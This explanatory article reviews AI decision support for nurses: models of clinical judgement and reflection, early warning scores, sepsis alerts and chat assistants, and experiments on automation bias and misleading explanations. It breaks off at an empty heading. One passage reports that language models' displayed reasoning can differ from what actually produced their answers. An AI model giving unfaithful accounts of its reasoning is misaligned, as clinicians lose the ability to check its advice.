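# AI decision support for nurses: designing tools that support professional reflection

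## What does professional reflection mean in nursing, and what do decision-support tools do?

AI decision support for nurses is software that gives a nurse a score, alert, recommendation, summary or answer about a particular patient. The simplest tools add up points for abnormal vital signs, and the newest answer typed questions in full sentences. Limongi (2026) argues in *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing journal editorial, that nurses receive most of the software's signals and respond to them most often, yet are the least involved in designing and evaluating it.

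Decision-support tools inform clinical judgement, which in nursing means a nurse's conclusion about what a patient needs and the decision to act, wait or call for help. Professional reflection means examining one's own reading of a situation, during or after the work, to revise it or learn from it. A tool can improve a nurse's immediate judgement and still leave the nurse with less to reflect on. Whether it does depends a good deal on when its output arrives in the nurse's thinking.

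### Clinical judgement, step by step

The most widely cited model of how nurses reach judgements has four steps: noticing, interpreting, responding and reflecting. The American nursing scholar Christine Tanner developed it in *Thinking Like a Nurse* (2006) from a review of nearly 200 studies.

An invented case illustrates the steps. A man of 71 is two days past bowel surgery. Yesterday he joked about the food, but this morning he answers in single words and has left his tea. His pulse is 104 and he takes 22 breaths a minute, both somewhat high, while his temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level are normal. The nurse first notices his silence. She then interprets the signs, which could come from pain, dehydration or a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel. Too much opioid would make him quiet but would also slow his breathing, so she sets that aside. She feels his abdomen, which is harder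 than yesterday, and sees that he has passed little urine. She responds by calling the surgical team, and the doctor orders fluids. Half an hour later his pulse has not come down. Dehydration alone no longer fits, so she calls again and asks for someone to come and see him. Two days later she hears that a scan found a leak, and she goes back over what she saw and when.

This example illustrates several of Tanner's conclusions. What nurses bring to a situation influences their judgements more than the objective data do, and sound judgement rests partly on knowing the patient's usual pattern of responses. A colleague from another ward could have read the man's pulse on the same chart but would not have known about his jokes. Tanner also found that nurses mix several kinds of reasoning. Tanner names these as analytic, intuitive and narrative in a later conference summary, *A Research-Based Model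 of Clinical Reasoning*. The nurse in the example reasons analytically when she checks each cause against the signs, intuitively when she sees at once that the man is unwell, and narratively when she understands this morning as a turn in the story of his recovery.

The studies behind the model describe how nurses think, mostly in acute hospital care, so they apply better to a surgical ward than to a nursing home. They are direct evidence about nurses, unlike much of the research on AI advice, but they do not prove that nurses who think this way are more often right.

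### Reflection during and after the work

The nurse reflected twice, once when the pulse failed to settle and once when she heard about the scan. The philosopher Donald Schön named these two kinds of reflection in his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*. Reflection-in-action happens while the situation is still unfolding and can change what the professional does next. Reflection-on-action happens afterwards and can only change what she does with later patients. Ausmed's *Reflection-in-Action to Enhance Healthcare Education and Practice* (2021), a teaching article for health workers, makes the same distinction.

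For Schön, reflection usually starts with surprise, when a situation develops in a way the professional did not expect. Similarly, Tanner reports that a breakdown in clinical judgement often triggers reflection on practice, and considers such reflection critical for building clinical knowledge. Both accounts matter for software because a nurse who is surprised that a patient's pulse stays high after fluids must have expected it to fall, based on her own explanation of the problem. If she gave the fluids because she was instructed to, without a view about why, she had no such expectation for the result to contradict.

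Patricia Benner's account of expertise applies the same idea to a nurse's whole career. *From Novice to Expert* (1984) describes five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. The novice works from rules that apply to any patient ("report a pulse above 100"). The competent nurse can plan and set priorities. The expert often sees at once what is wrong, and analyses the case step by step when it is unfamiliar or her first impression proves wrong. Years of service alone do not move a nurse through these stages. Benner uses "experience" to mean that real cases have corrected and refined the nurse's expectations. In her writing on education, she therefore wants teachers to treat clinical reasoning as a realistic rehearsal for practice, in which students have to recognise what kind of situation they are in and what is at stake for the patient.

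Benner based her stages on interviews with nurses and observation of them, so they describe how skill looks and feels rather than measure accuracy. This section needs only the weaker claim that nurses learn judgement by judging particular cases and finding out what happened. If so, a tool that takes over the judging may also take away some of the learning, and nurses who have seen the fewest cases could lose the most.

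### The tools and where they enter

On a ward, "AI" refers to two kinds of software. Hartin and Baretta (2026), in *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education*, distinguish generative AI, which produces new text on request, from decision support, which runs on fixed rules or predictive models inside the hospital's systems. They describe sepsis alerts and fall-risk algorithms as already routine, and found that the 119 papers they reviewed on generative AI in nursing education hardly acknowledged this.

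**Early warning systems** estimate the risk that a patient will soon deteriorate. The National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians publishes in the United Kingdom, gives each vital sign between 0 and 3 points and adds them up. The man in the example would get 2 points for his breathing and 1 for his pulse. His total of 3 is below the threshold of 5 for an urgent review, and neither his silence nor his hard abdomen counts towards it. Newer systems replace the fixed points with a statistical model fitted to the records of past patients. Both kinds of system help with noticing, because they draw attention to a patient without identifying the cause.

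Some tools also tell nurses how to respond. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Supporting Nurses' Clinical Decision‐Making* (Mikkonen, Tuunainen and colleagues, 2025) describes software on a 40-bed Canadian medical ward that turned each set of observations into a coloured message. Green meant the patient was stable. Yellow meant the nurse should order a first set of tests, and red meant the nurse should also order a second set and urgently contact senior medical staff. Staff ordered tests and reached senior colleagues sooner with the software than without it. The tool moves from noticing to responding without requiring the nurse to work out what is wrong.

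**Sepsis alerts** give an early warning, but they also offer an interpretation by naming sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse then has to confirm or reject a diagnosis instead of finding one.

**Triage aids** sort patients by urgency, in an emergency department or over the telephone, so they help nurses with interpreting and responding. One study in the review by Mikkonen and colleagues gave 11 American nurses who care for people with intellectual disabilities an algorithm for assessing seizures by telephone. Over three months, their average confidence rose from 15.6 to 17.6 on a scale with a maximum of 20. The study had no comparison group of nurses without the algorithm, and greater confidence is a benefit only if the nurses' decisions were good.

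**Care-plan suggestions** propose next steps, such as nursing interventions, a turning schedule or arrangements for going home. They come in at the responding stage. In another of the reviewed studies, admitting nurses on six American hospital units answered a few screening questions, and the software told discharge planners which patients were at high risk of readmission. Readmissions within 30 days among those patients fell from 22.2% to 9.4%. This is a large drop, but the study compared a few weeks before the change with a few weeks after.

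**Chat assistants** run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and the nurse's question determines which step of clinical judgment they support. A nurse can ask for help with interpreting ("What can raise the pulse two days after bowel surgery?") or with choosing a response ("What should I do?"). The medical publisher Elsevier launched an assistant for nurses on 30 September 2026 and, in *Elsevier launches ClinicalKey Nursing AI*, promises fast, traceable answers at the point of care.

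| Kind of tool | What the nurse receives | Step it enters | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning system | A risk score or colour | Noticing | The cause, and what to do |
| Sepsis alert | A warning that names a condition | Noticing and interpreting | Whether the condition fits this patient |
| Triage aid | A level of urgency | Interpreting and responding | Whether the patient is an exception |
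| Care-plan suggestion | A proposed action | Responding | Whether the action suits this patient |
| Chat assistant | An answer in prose | Any, depending on the question | Whether the answer is right and applies here |

None of the five is mainly for reflection. In *From data to meaning*, Alves and Alves (2025) suggest that AI could record how and why a team reached a decision, for use in a later debriefing, but they report no trial of this.

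Research on whether these tools improve nurses' own decisions is limited. Mikkonen and colleagues screened 3,610 publications and found eight intervention studies. These met an average of 31% of the criteria on a standard quality checklist, and none reported following up on lasting effects on nurses' decisions. Fernandes, Shinners and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, included 13 publications, six of them reviews of other work, and found that AI was applied mainly in critical care. The early results are encouraging about speed and some patient outcomes, but they do not show how a nurse reasons after five years with such a tool.

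### Supporting judgement or replacing it

One way to judge whether a tool supports reflection or replaces it is to ask the nurse afterwards whether she can give her own reasons for the decision and whether she could have reached a different one. Her answers are a better guide than the tool's place in Tanner's sequence, which does not settle the question.

Suppose the screen beside the surgical patient turns red and displays an instruction to call the surgeon, and the nurse calls. If she can explain the call only by pointing to the red screen, the tool has replaced her judgment, even though the call was right. Now suppose the screen shows that his risk has risen since midnight and that breathing and pulse account for most of the rise. She connects this with his silence and his hard abdomen, and calls. She can explain why, and if his abdomen had been soft and his pain plainly out of control,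 she might have treated the pain and checked him again in half an hour.

The second question is needed because the first is too easy to pass. People are good at finding reasons for what they have already done, and a nurse who simply followed the advice could still cite the breathing rate shown on the screen. We can tell whether she could have decided otherwise only when the advice is wrong or the patient is unusual. Her ability to decide otherwise also depends on her circumstances, such as whether she has time to examine the patient and permission to depart from the advice.

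Alves and Alves similarly distinguish consulting a device from exercising one's own judgement. They retell the case of Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate, to argue that something is lost even when recommendations are accurate on average. They then weigh three principles from the philosophical literature. One is that people should use their own reasoning as fully as they can, and another is that they should defer to the machine wherever it is more reliable. Alves and Alves prefer the third, a middle course called "epistemic heed", in which the nurse still judges for herself but pays close attention to the output as one of her inputs.

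This understates the case for deferring to a tool. If the tool is right more often than the nurse, the patient may do better that day if she follows it, whether or not she knows the reasons for its advice. Nobody wants a nurse to stop and reflect before responding to a cardiac arrest alarm. The two questions therefore cannot replace a check on accuracy, since a nurse can pass both and still be wrong. They test whether she is still doing the kind of thinking that nurses learn from, according to Tanner and Benner, and whether anyone at the bedside could catch the tool's errors.

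### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence to the contrary. Limongi gives the example of a newly qualified nurse who sees a patient getting subtly worse but puts off telling anyone because "the system did not flag anything". The surgical patient, whose score was 3, could have been harmed in this way.

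Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. For example, a triage aid rates a woman with jaw pain and nausea as low urgency, and the nurse sends her to the waiting room although she is having a heart attack. Automation bias is one cause, but a nurse with no other evidence may also have good reason to follow the advice.

Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. In a second scene from Limongi, a ward nurse gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. This does no harm if the patient is stable, but it is under-reliance if the patient has sepsis. The dismissal looks the same in both cases, so how often nurses accept or override a tool's advice is a poor measure of how well they use it.

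### How many nurses use AI

In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells clinical reference software, 32% of nurses used AI several times a day, up from 16% in 2025 (*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*). In total, 44% used it at least once a day, a further 26% used it at least weekly, and 18% never did. *Nurses' daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026), published in the trade magazine Becker's Hospital Review on 26 October 2026, gives matching figures and almost certainly draws on this survey, but it reports that daily use doubled to 32%.

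According to the press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed only 152 American nurses from online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a figure of 32%. In the same survey, 74% of clinicians (doctors and nurses together) were worried about deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse.

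Other surveys scatter widely:

- Nurse.org, a website for nurses, put use at work at 25% in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*.
- An Elsevier survey of 692 nurses found 41%, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*. Its respondents, doctors included, came from 118 countries.
- Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) has 44% of American nurses, up from 15% a year earlier.
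- McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports more than three quarters, of whom few are heavy users.

These bodies all have a commercial interest in nurses or health care, and they asked different people different questions. The evidence for growth over the past year is good, but it doesn't support a single figure for "nurses who use AI."

Most of this use is also only loosely related to clinical judgement. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, nurses most often named summarising literature or analysing data (43%), writing material for patients (41%) and checking drug interactions (37%). Incredible Health likewise found that nurses use AI mostly for administrative work, in which it includes documentation, patient education and looking up references. Yet the surveys probably understate how many nurses work with decision-support tools. Wolters Kluwer asked about generative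 AI, which excludes early warning scores and sepsis alerts. These appear automatically through the patient's record, and nurses may never think of them as AI.

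## What happens to nurses' judgement when the AI is right, and when it is wrong?

An early warning score can change how worried a nurse is about a patient, even if she believes she has made up her own mind. An accurate score improves her judgement, but a badly misleading score can leave her less worried about a patient in danger than she would normally be about a stable patient. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment that Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025.

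### The Ohio State experiment

The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, according to the university's own account, Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant monitored patients remotely, on a screen, and worked through ten historical cases from intensive care. The screen always showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added:

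- **No AI:** the patient's data alone.
- **Prediction:** a percentage, drawn as a solid red bar, for how likely the patient was to need emergency care.
- **Highlighted data:** marks on the readings that the AI treated as relevant, without a percentage.
- **Both:** the red bar and the highlighted data together.

Participants then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers' 2025 article in AI Frontiers, gives the scale as 1 to 10.) High concern counted as good performance for emergency patients, and low concern for the others. Because participants did not have to name a cause or choose a treatment, the experiment mostly tests noticing, the first step in Tanner's model.

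Participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding highlighted data to the prediction made no significant difference. Highlighted data alone pushed judgement in the same directions, but less strongly. In some cases, participants followed the prediction even though the data on the screen did not support it.

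The misleading predictions also led participants to misjudge easy cases. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom participants assessed without difficulty when they had no AI. When shown its predictions, participants rated emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse, even though one would expect people to overrule the algorithm on these cases. Neither the people nor the algorithm was better across all ten cases, so each could in principle have made up for the other's weaknesses.

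### What a fall of more than 100% means

The AI Frontiers article defines these percentages as the change in concern relative to how well participants told emergency patients from the others without AI. They don't measure the share of correct answers, which could not fall by more than 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants without AI rate emergency patients at 7 on average and stable patients at 4. The percentages are shares of this 3-point gap. A fall of 100% is a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient gets a 4, the usual rating for a stable patient. A fall of 120% is a shift of 3.6 points, so the emergency patient gets a 3.4. In this example, the best predictions would improve ratings by 1.6 to 2 points.

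These extremes do not show that the tool made people perform worse on average. If every prediction produced either a gain of 60% or a loss of 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges, the average effect would stay positive until more than about a third of the predictions were misleading. A reasonably accurate tool would mislead much less often than that.

Morey, Rayo and Woods object to averages of this kind because many small gains can hide a rare but severe failure. This is a good objection on a ward, where slightly better ratings for ten patients the nurse would have checked anyway do not make up for one she leaves alone while he deteriorates. But a gain can also be large, since a correct warning about a patient nobody was worried about could save his life. A hospital needs to know which patients gain and which lose, which the average does not show.

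### Why "stay critical" is weak advice

Morey, Rayo and Woods concluded from follow-on analyses that participants could not reliably recognise when the AI's predictions were right or wrong, and that the predictions seemed to change how they thought about the patient. Participants had not made too little effort or consciously left the decision to the AI. This contradicts the assumption behind telling nurses to stay critical, which is that those who follow a wrong score have stopped thinking for themselves and could start again if reminded.

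The surgical patient from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose a screen shows that his risk of an emergency is 4%. The nurse still reads his chart, but she now attributes his pulse of 104 to pain and his 22 breaths a minute to the effort of sitting up. If asked afterwards, she would truthfully say that she had considered the evidence and reached her own view. The experiment does not establish that participants reasoned this way, but such reasoning would produce the same results.

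A reminder to be critical does little to help a nurse in this position. She does not know which predictions are wrong, so she cannot be sceptical of only those, and if she discounts every prediction she loses the benefit of the right ones. Following a specific instruction, such as to examine the patient before looking at the score, at least gives her fresh evidence.

People can also miss a tool's errors when it makes many. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had got worse,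 and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants classified each sound on their own before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not decline, but their confidence in it fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted their own judgement instead of the AI, which they had been told was 96% accurate. None of the participants were nurses, and the AI's collapse to 0% accuracy within 40 recordings was artificial. A slower or patchier decline on a ward would probably be harder to spot.

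### How far the Ohio State result carries over

Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so this is essentially a study of students. The analysis adjusted for clinical experience, but 12 nurses are too few to show much about how someone with 15 years on a ward would respond. The large number of students makes it unlikely that the result is due to chance in who took part. It does not make up for the small number of cases, because the figures for the "most misleading" predictions must come from only a few patients.

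Participants also had only brief training with the tool. A nurse who has used a score for a year may have learned where it tends to go wrong, or may trust it more because it is usually right.

The experimental setting removed much of what nurses use to challenge a score. Participants could not see that a patient had stopped joking, feel that his abdomen was hard, or check on him again half an hour later. A bedside nurse can do these things, so she might resist a wrong prediction better, although other patients and constant interruptions could make her resist it less. The experiment is good evidence that a misleading prediction can override a sound reading of a chart, but the size of the effect on a real ward is unknown.

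### Other experiments with nurses

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, a German research group (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues) tested 133 nurses and 77 doctors on a narrower task, deciding from a photograph whether the skin around a chronic wound is macerated (swollen and softened by fluid). Participants judged six images alone and then six with an AI's recommendation. They knew they would get recommendations but not that these could be wrong, and half of them were. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), nurses' average agreement with wrong recommendations was 0.39 and doctors' was 0.38, with "not sure" counting as half an agreement. After adjustment for training, skill and other factors, doctors agreed significantly less often than nurses.

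Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 doctors and nurses on the same task. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of being right (odds of one to one) to about 91% (ten to one). An incorrect recommendation lowered accuracy correspondingly. Introducing the AI had no clear overall effect compared with the baseline, and profession made no significant difference to accuracy this time. The two papers' experiments are so similar that they may share participants, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

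Nurses can also distrust advice and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 registered nurses and 9 doctors 21 short written cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Ten recommendations were correct and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong ones. They rejected 16% of the correct ones, or 13% excluding cases they didn't answer within the 45-second limit.

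The participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to some degree. They also rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, before learning whether the advice was correct. The acceptance rate is still striking because participants got feedback after every case and could see that the AI was wrong about half the time. These results call for caution because the participants came from a paid online panel that did not check their licences, and they judged medical diagnoses, which most nurses do not do at work. Choudhury and colleagues call the study a pilot.

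When a tool withholds wrong advice, people still judge differently than they would have without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 259 American hospital clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Their choices were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw wrong predictions. A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians failed to treat conditions that needed treatment significantly more often than they did without AI. Ward nurses do not usually choose drugs for respiratory failure, but the finding matters for them because their tools give no advice most of the time, and a nurse may infer something from its absence.

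None of these experiments shows how nurses' reliance changes as a tool becomes more accurate. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) wanted to calculate how accurate a tool must be before nurses can use it safely, but found no data from nurses on how reliance changes with accuracy. The simulation therefore used results from lay volunteers who predicted the outcomes of speed dates.

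### Does experience protect?

Several studies, mostly of doctors, suggest that AI advice affects clinicians' judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

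| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell by more than 33 percentage points. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections. On its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people towards the wrong diagnosis, medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for all participants.

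Morey, Rayo and Woods, however, write that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but only about 11 of their 48 participants were experienced doctors, too few to rule out an effect.

Evidence that includes nurses is mixed on whether experience protects against wrong advice. In the 2026 wound study by Kücking and colleagues, longer work experience raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.89. That figure covers all decisions, including those where the advice was right, although Tajima cites it as evidence that experienced staff are less susceptible to wrong advice. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, whose participants were mostly nurses, those with more than ten years' experience showed a larger drop in trust when a recommendation was wrong. That analysis was exploratory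 and measured trust, not whether participants rejected the advice.

Better judgement is more clearly linked to specific training than to years of service. In the earlier wound study, Kücking and colleagues found that average agreement with wrong recommendations was 0.29 among participants with certified wound care training and 0.46 among those without it. Age made no difference. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025) tested 481 health professionals without any AI. Those with a relevant qualification judged 85% of the images correctly, while those without one judged 73% correctly. Years of work experience had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for qualifications and confidence.

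People without a qualification got about 27% of images wrong when they had no AI advice, so they would probably have made some of the errors counted as agreement with wrong advice anyway. This comparison is rough because the images differed. The studies also do not prove that training causes the resistance to wrong advice, since nurses who choose a wound course may already be more skilled or more interested in wounds.

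Still, the pattern fits Benner's idea that experience consists of expectations corrected by real cases. Nurses judge maceration by eye, usually with no laboratory test to confirm it, so a nurse can assess wounds for 20 years and seldom find out that she was wrong. A course can provide some of that correction. If this is right, an experienced nurse would be less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice on problems where she has regularly learned the outcome, but could be misled as easily as a beginner on an unfamiliar ward.

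This also makes it harder to decide who should get a tool. Busch, Kücking and Hübner conclude in *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care* that those who gain most from AI are also the most vulnerable to it. A certified wound nurse has little need of software that detects maceration, while a nurse on a general ward could benefit from it far more but is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

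## Do explanations help a nurse question the advice?

An explanation helps a nurse question a tool's advice when it lets her spot an error with less effort than assessing the patient from scratch. Many explanations don't do this. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting the relevant data did not significantly change how people used the predictions, and research from 2026 shows that a well-written explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

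### What a nurse can check

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a 2026 user study, defines explanations as simplified representations of how a model gets from its inputs to its prediction. Tools may also show a confidence figure or a written argument to support their output, but these may not represent that process at all. Suppose software rates the surgical patient from the earlier sections as low risk, and his nurse wants to know whether to believe the rating.

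Some explanations show which data most affected the score. Here, the screen marks the patient's normal temperature and blood pressure as the main reasons for his low score. The nurse can take both again, check that the readings are recent, and notice that his silence and hard abdomen are not on the list. She cannot check whether the software gave each reading the right weight, because the weights come from data on thousands of patients she has not seen.

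**Similar past patients.** The screen shows five earlier patients with comparable readings, four of whom recovered without trouble. The nurse can ask whether they had the same operation and were at the same stage of recovery, but she cannot see which patients the software left out or whether any of the five had a hard abdomen that nobody recorded.

The screen may also show a confidence figure, such as 91%. A nurse can't check this figure at the bedside. Only the hospital can test it, by following many patients with that figure and counting how often the prediction came true. If the figure passes this test, the nurse can still use it to decide which predictions to check more closely.

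A language model can give written reasons for its advice. For example, a chat assistant might write that pain probably explains a patient's fast pulse, since he has no fever. The nurse can check each stated fact against the chart and ask the patient how much pain he is in, but she cannot tell from the text whether these reasons influenced the model's answer.

With all four, the nurse can mostly check what went into the advice. The best evidence that the low rating is wrong comes from her examination of the patient's abdomen.

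### The argument that explanations expose errors

If someone types a patient's breathing rate as 12 instead of 22, a low score alone doesn't show the nurse the error. But if the screen lists "breathing rate 12" among the reasons for the score, a nurse who has just counted 22 sees the mistake and disregards the score.

The argument works in this case because the explanation reflects how the tool calculated the score, the nurse has time to read it, and comparing two numbers takes less effort than reassessing the patient.

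Explanations often don't reflect how a system produced its output. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that most explanation methods make a system look more interpretable than it is. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) says that the reasoning steps a language model displays do not always match the process behind its answer. Users often see only a summary of these steps. If a language model explained the mistaken score by citing the patient's normal temperature, the nurse would check his temperature, find it normal and trust the score more.

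Lack and colleagues note that even a faithful explanation may accurately describe how a system reached a wrong output without leading anyone to reject that output. For example, a mark beside a pulse of 104 looks the same whether the software has estimated the risk well or badly.

### Whether anyone has time to check

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people use explanations when they have time. This small study tested an assistant called AICare with 16 participants from kidney and obstetric departments in China. Two were nurses, and the rest were doctors, medical students and an intern. AICare plots a patient's risk over successive visits, lists the readings that contributed most and adds a summary by a language model. Each participant judged five real cases with AICare and five from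 a plain record, estimating the risk of death within a year or of premature birth.

Participants reported a lower mental workload and more confidence in their assessments with AICare. The researchers compared accuracy for eight participants, who scored 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and chance could easily produce it in so small a group.

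In screen recordings of 12 participants, those with more than five years' experience inspected individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as those with less. Zhu and colleagues describe the experienced group as testing the software's logic and the junior group as using it to structure their analysis. Only three of the 12 were junior, so the difference is at most suggestive.

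The experienced participants averaged 132 seconds per case with AICare and 114 without it, but that difference was not significant either. At 132 seconds per case, a nurse with eight patients would need almost 18 minutes to review them all once, and the participants worked in a quiet office without interruptions.

The interviews come closest to evidence about reflection. Participants said they quickly rejected the software's reasoning when it contradicted medical logic, but some reconsidered the case when the reasoning differed from their own and had plausible evidence behind it. One nurse found the trend over time far more useful than a single score. However, the study compared AICare with no AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

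### When checking costs less than solving

The best evidence about the effort of checking an AI's answer comes from experiments with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, often without noticing, the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as solving the problem, the explanation gives them no new reason to engage. This would explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance.

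Five studies tested the idea with 731 people from an online panel. Participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall.

- **Harder mazes.** In the first study, with 340 participants, some saw only the suggested exit and others also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path made no notable difference on grids of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On grids of 50 by 50, where finding the way alone is slow, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy.
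- **Harder explanations.** The second study replaced the highlighted path with a list of moves ("left, up, right"). People over-relied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- **Obvious errors.** In the third study, one version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher stakes.** Participants in the fourth study over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
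- **The value of an explanation.** The fifth study measured what explanations were worth to people in money. They valued them more when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to follow.

These results seem to conflict with the Ohio State researchers' view that lack of effort was not why people followed wrong predictions. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. Anyone can check the answer to a maze by tracing the path, so extra effort helps. But a nurse who studies a chart harder may only find more ways to interpret it as consistent with the score.

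In the mazes, the explanation also always revealed the error, but on a ward it may not. A nurse can see at once that the mistyped breathing rate is wrong, just as participants could see that a path went through a wall. She can also see the error when a drug dose is worked out for a patient of 90 kg and the woman in the bed plainly weighs about 50. If a risk score gives too little weight to a slightly raised pulse, she can't see the mistake in this way, however clearly the screen presents the score. The maze studies therefore support explanations that include something the nurse can check against the patient. They give little support to explanations in general, and their participants were lay people whose decisions affected nobody's health.

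### When the explanation is wrong

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested what happens when the explanation itself misleads. They randomly assigned 111 medical students, who had not yet started their main hospital placements, to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group got no explanations, another got correct ones from an AI, and the third got misleading ones that often reasoned from true premises to a false conclusion. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the main figures:

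| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (3-point scale) | Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer by about two thirds, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them. Both kinds raised confidence by about the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading explanations were equally confident either way. They had lost the doubt that might have led them to ask someone.

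The evidence that misleading explanations did harm is more convincing than the evidence that correct ones didn't help. The figures imply that students given misleading explanations chose the wrong answer those explanations promoted in about 64% of all their responses, yet students given correct explanations chose the right answer only 23% of the time. Students who simply believed what they read would have followed both kinds of explanation. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less firmly to one option, in which case the two groups' explanations differed in more than whether they were true. The questions were also very hard for these students. Without help, they scored about as well as they would have by guessing among five options, so they had little knowledge to test an explanation against.

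The trial resembled an exam more than clinical work, and nobody supervised the students, as Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in their editorial on it, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. A newly qualified nurse on a ward can ask a colleague, but she is still like these students when a tool explains a condition she has never managed.

More knowledge appears to help people question AI advice. A study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 compared all four kinds of explanation on photographs of skin disease. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, reports nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care doctors. Written reasons improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Doctors' accuracy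 held steady when the AI was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with only a prediction and a confidence figure. Similar images, heat maps and written reasons all helped them less, and written reasons helped least. Orson Xu, who led the study, explains that a doctor checks the AI against a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. A nurse can be in either position on the same shift. She may know what a pressure sore looks like but have no view about a rare rash.

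### Displayed reasoning steps

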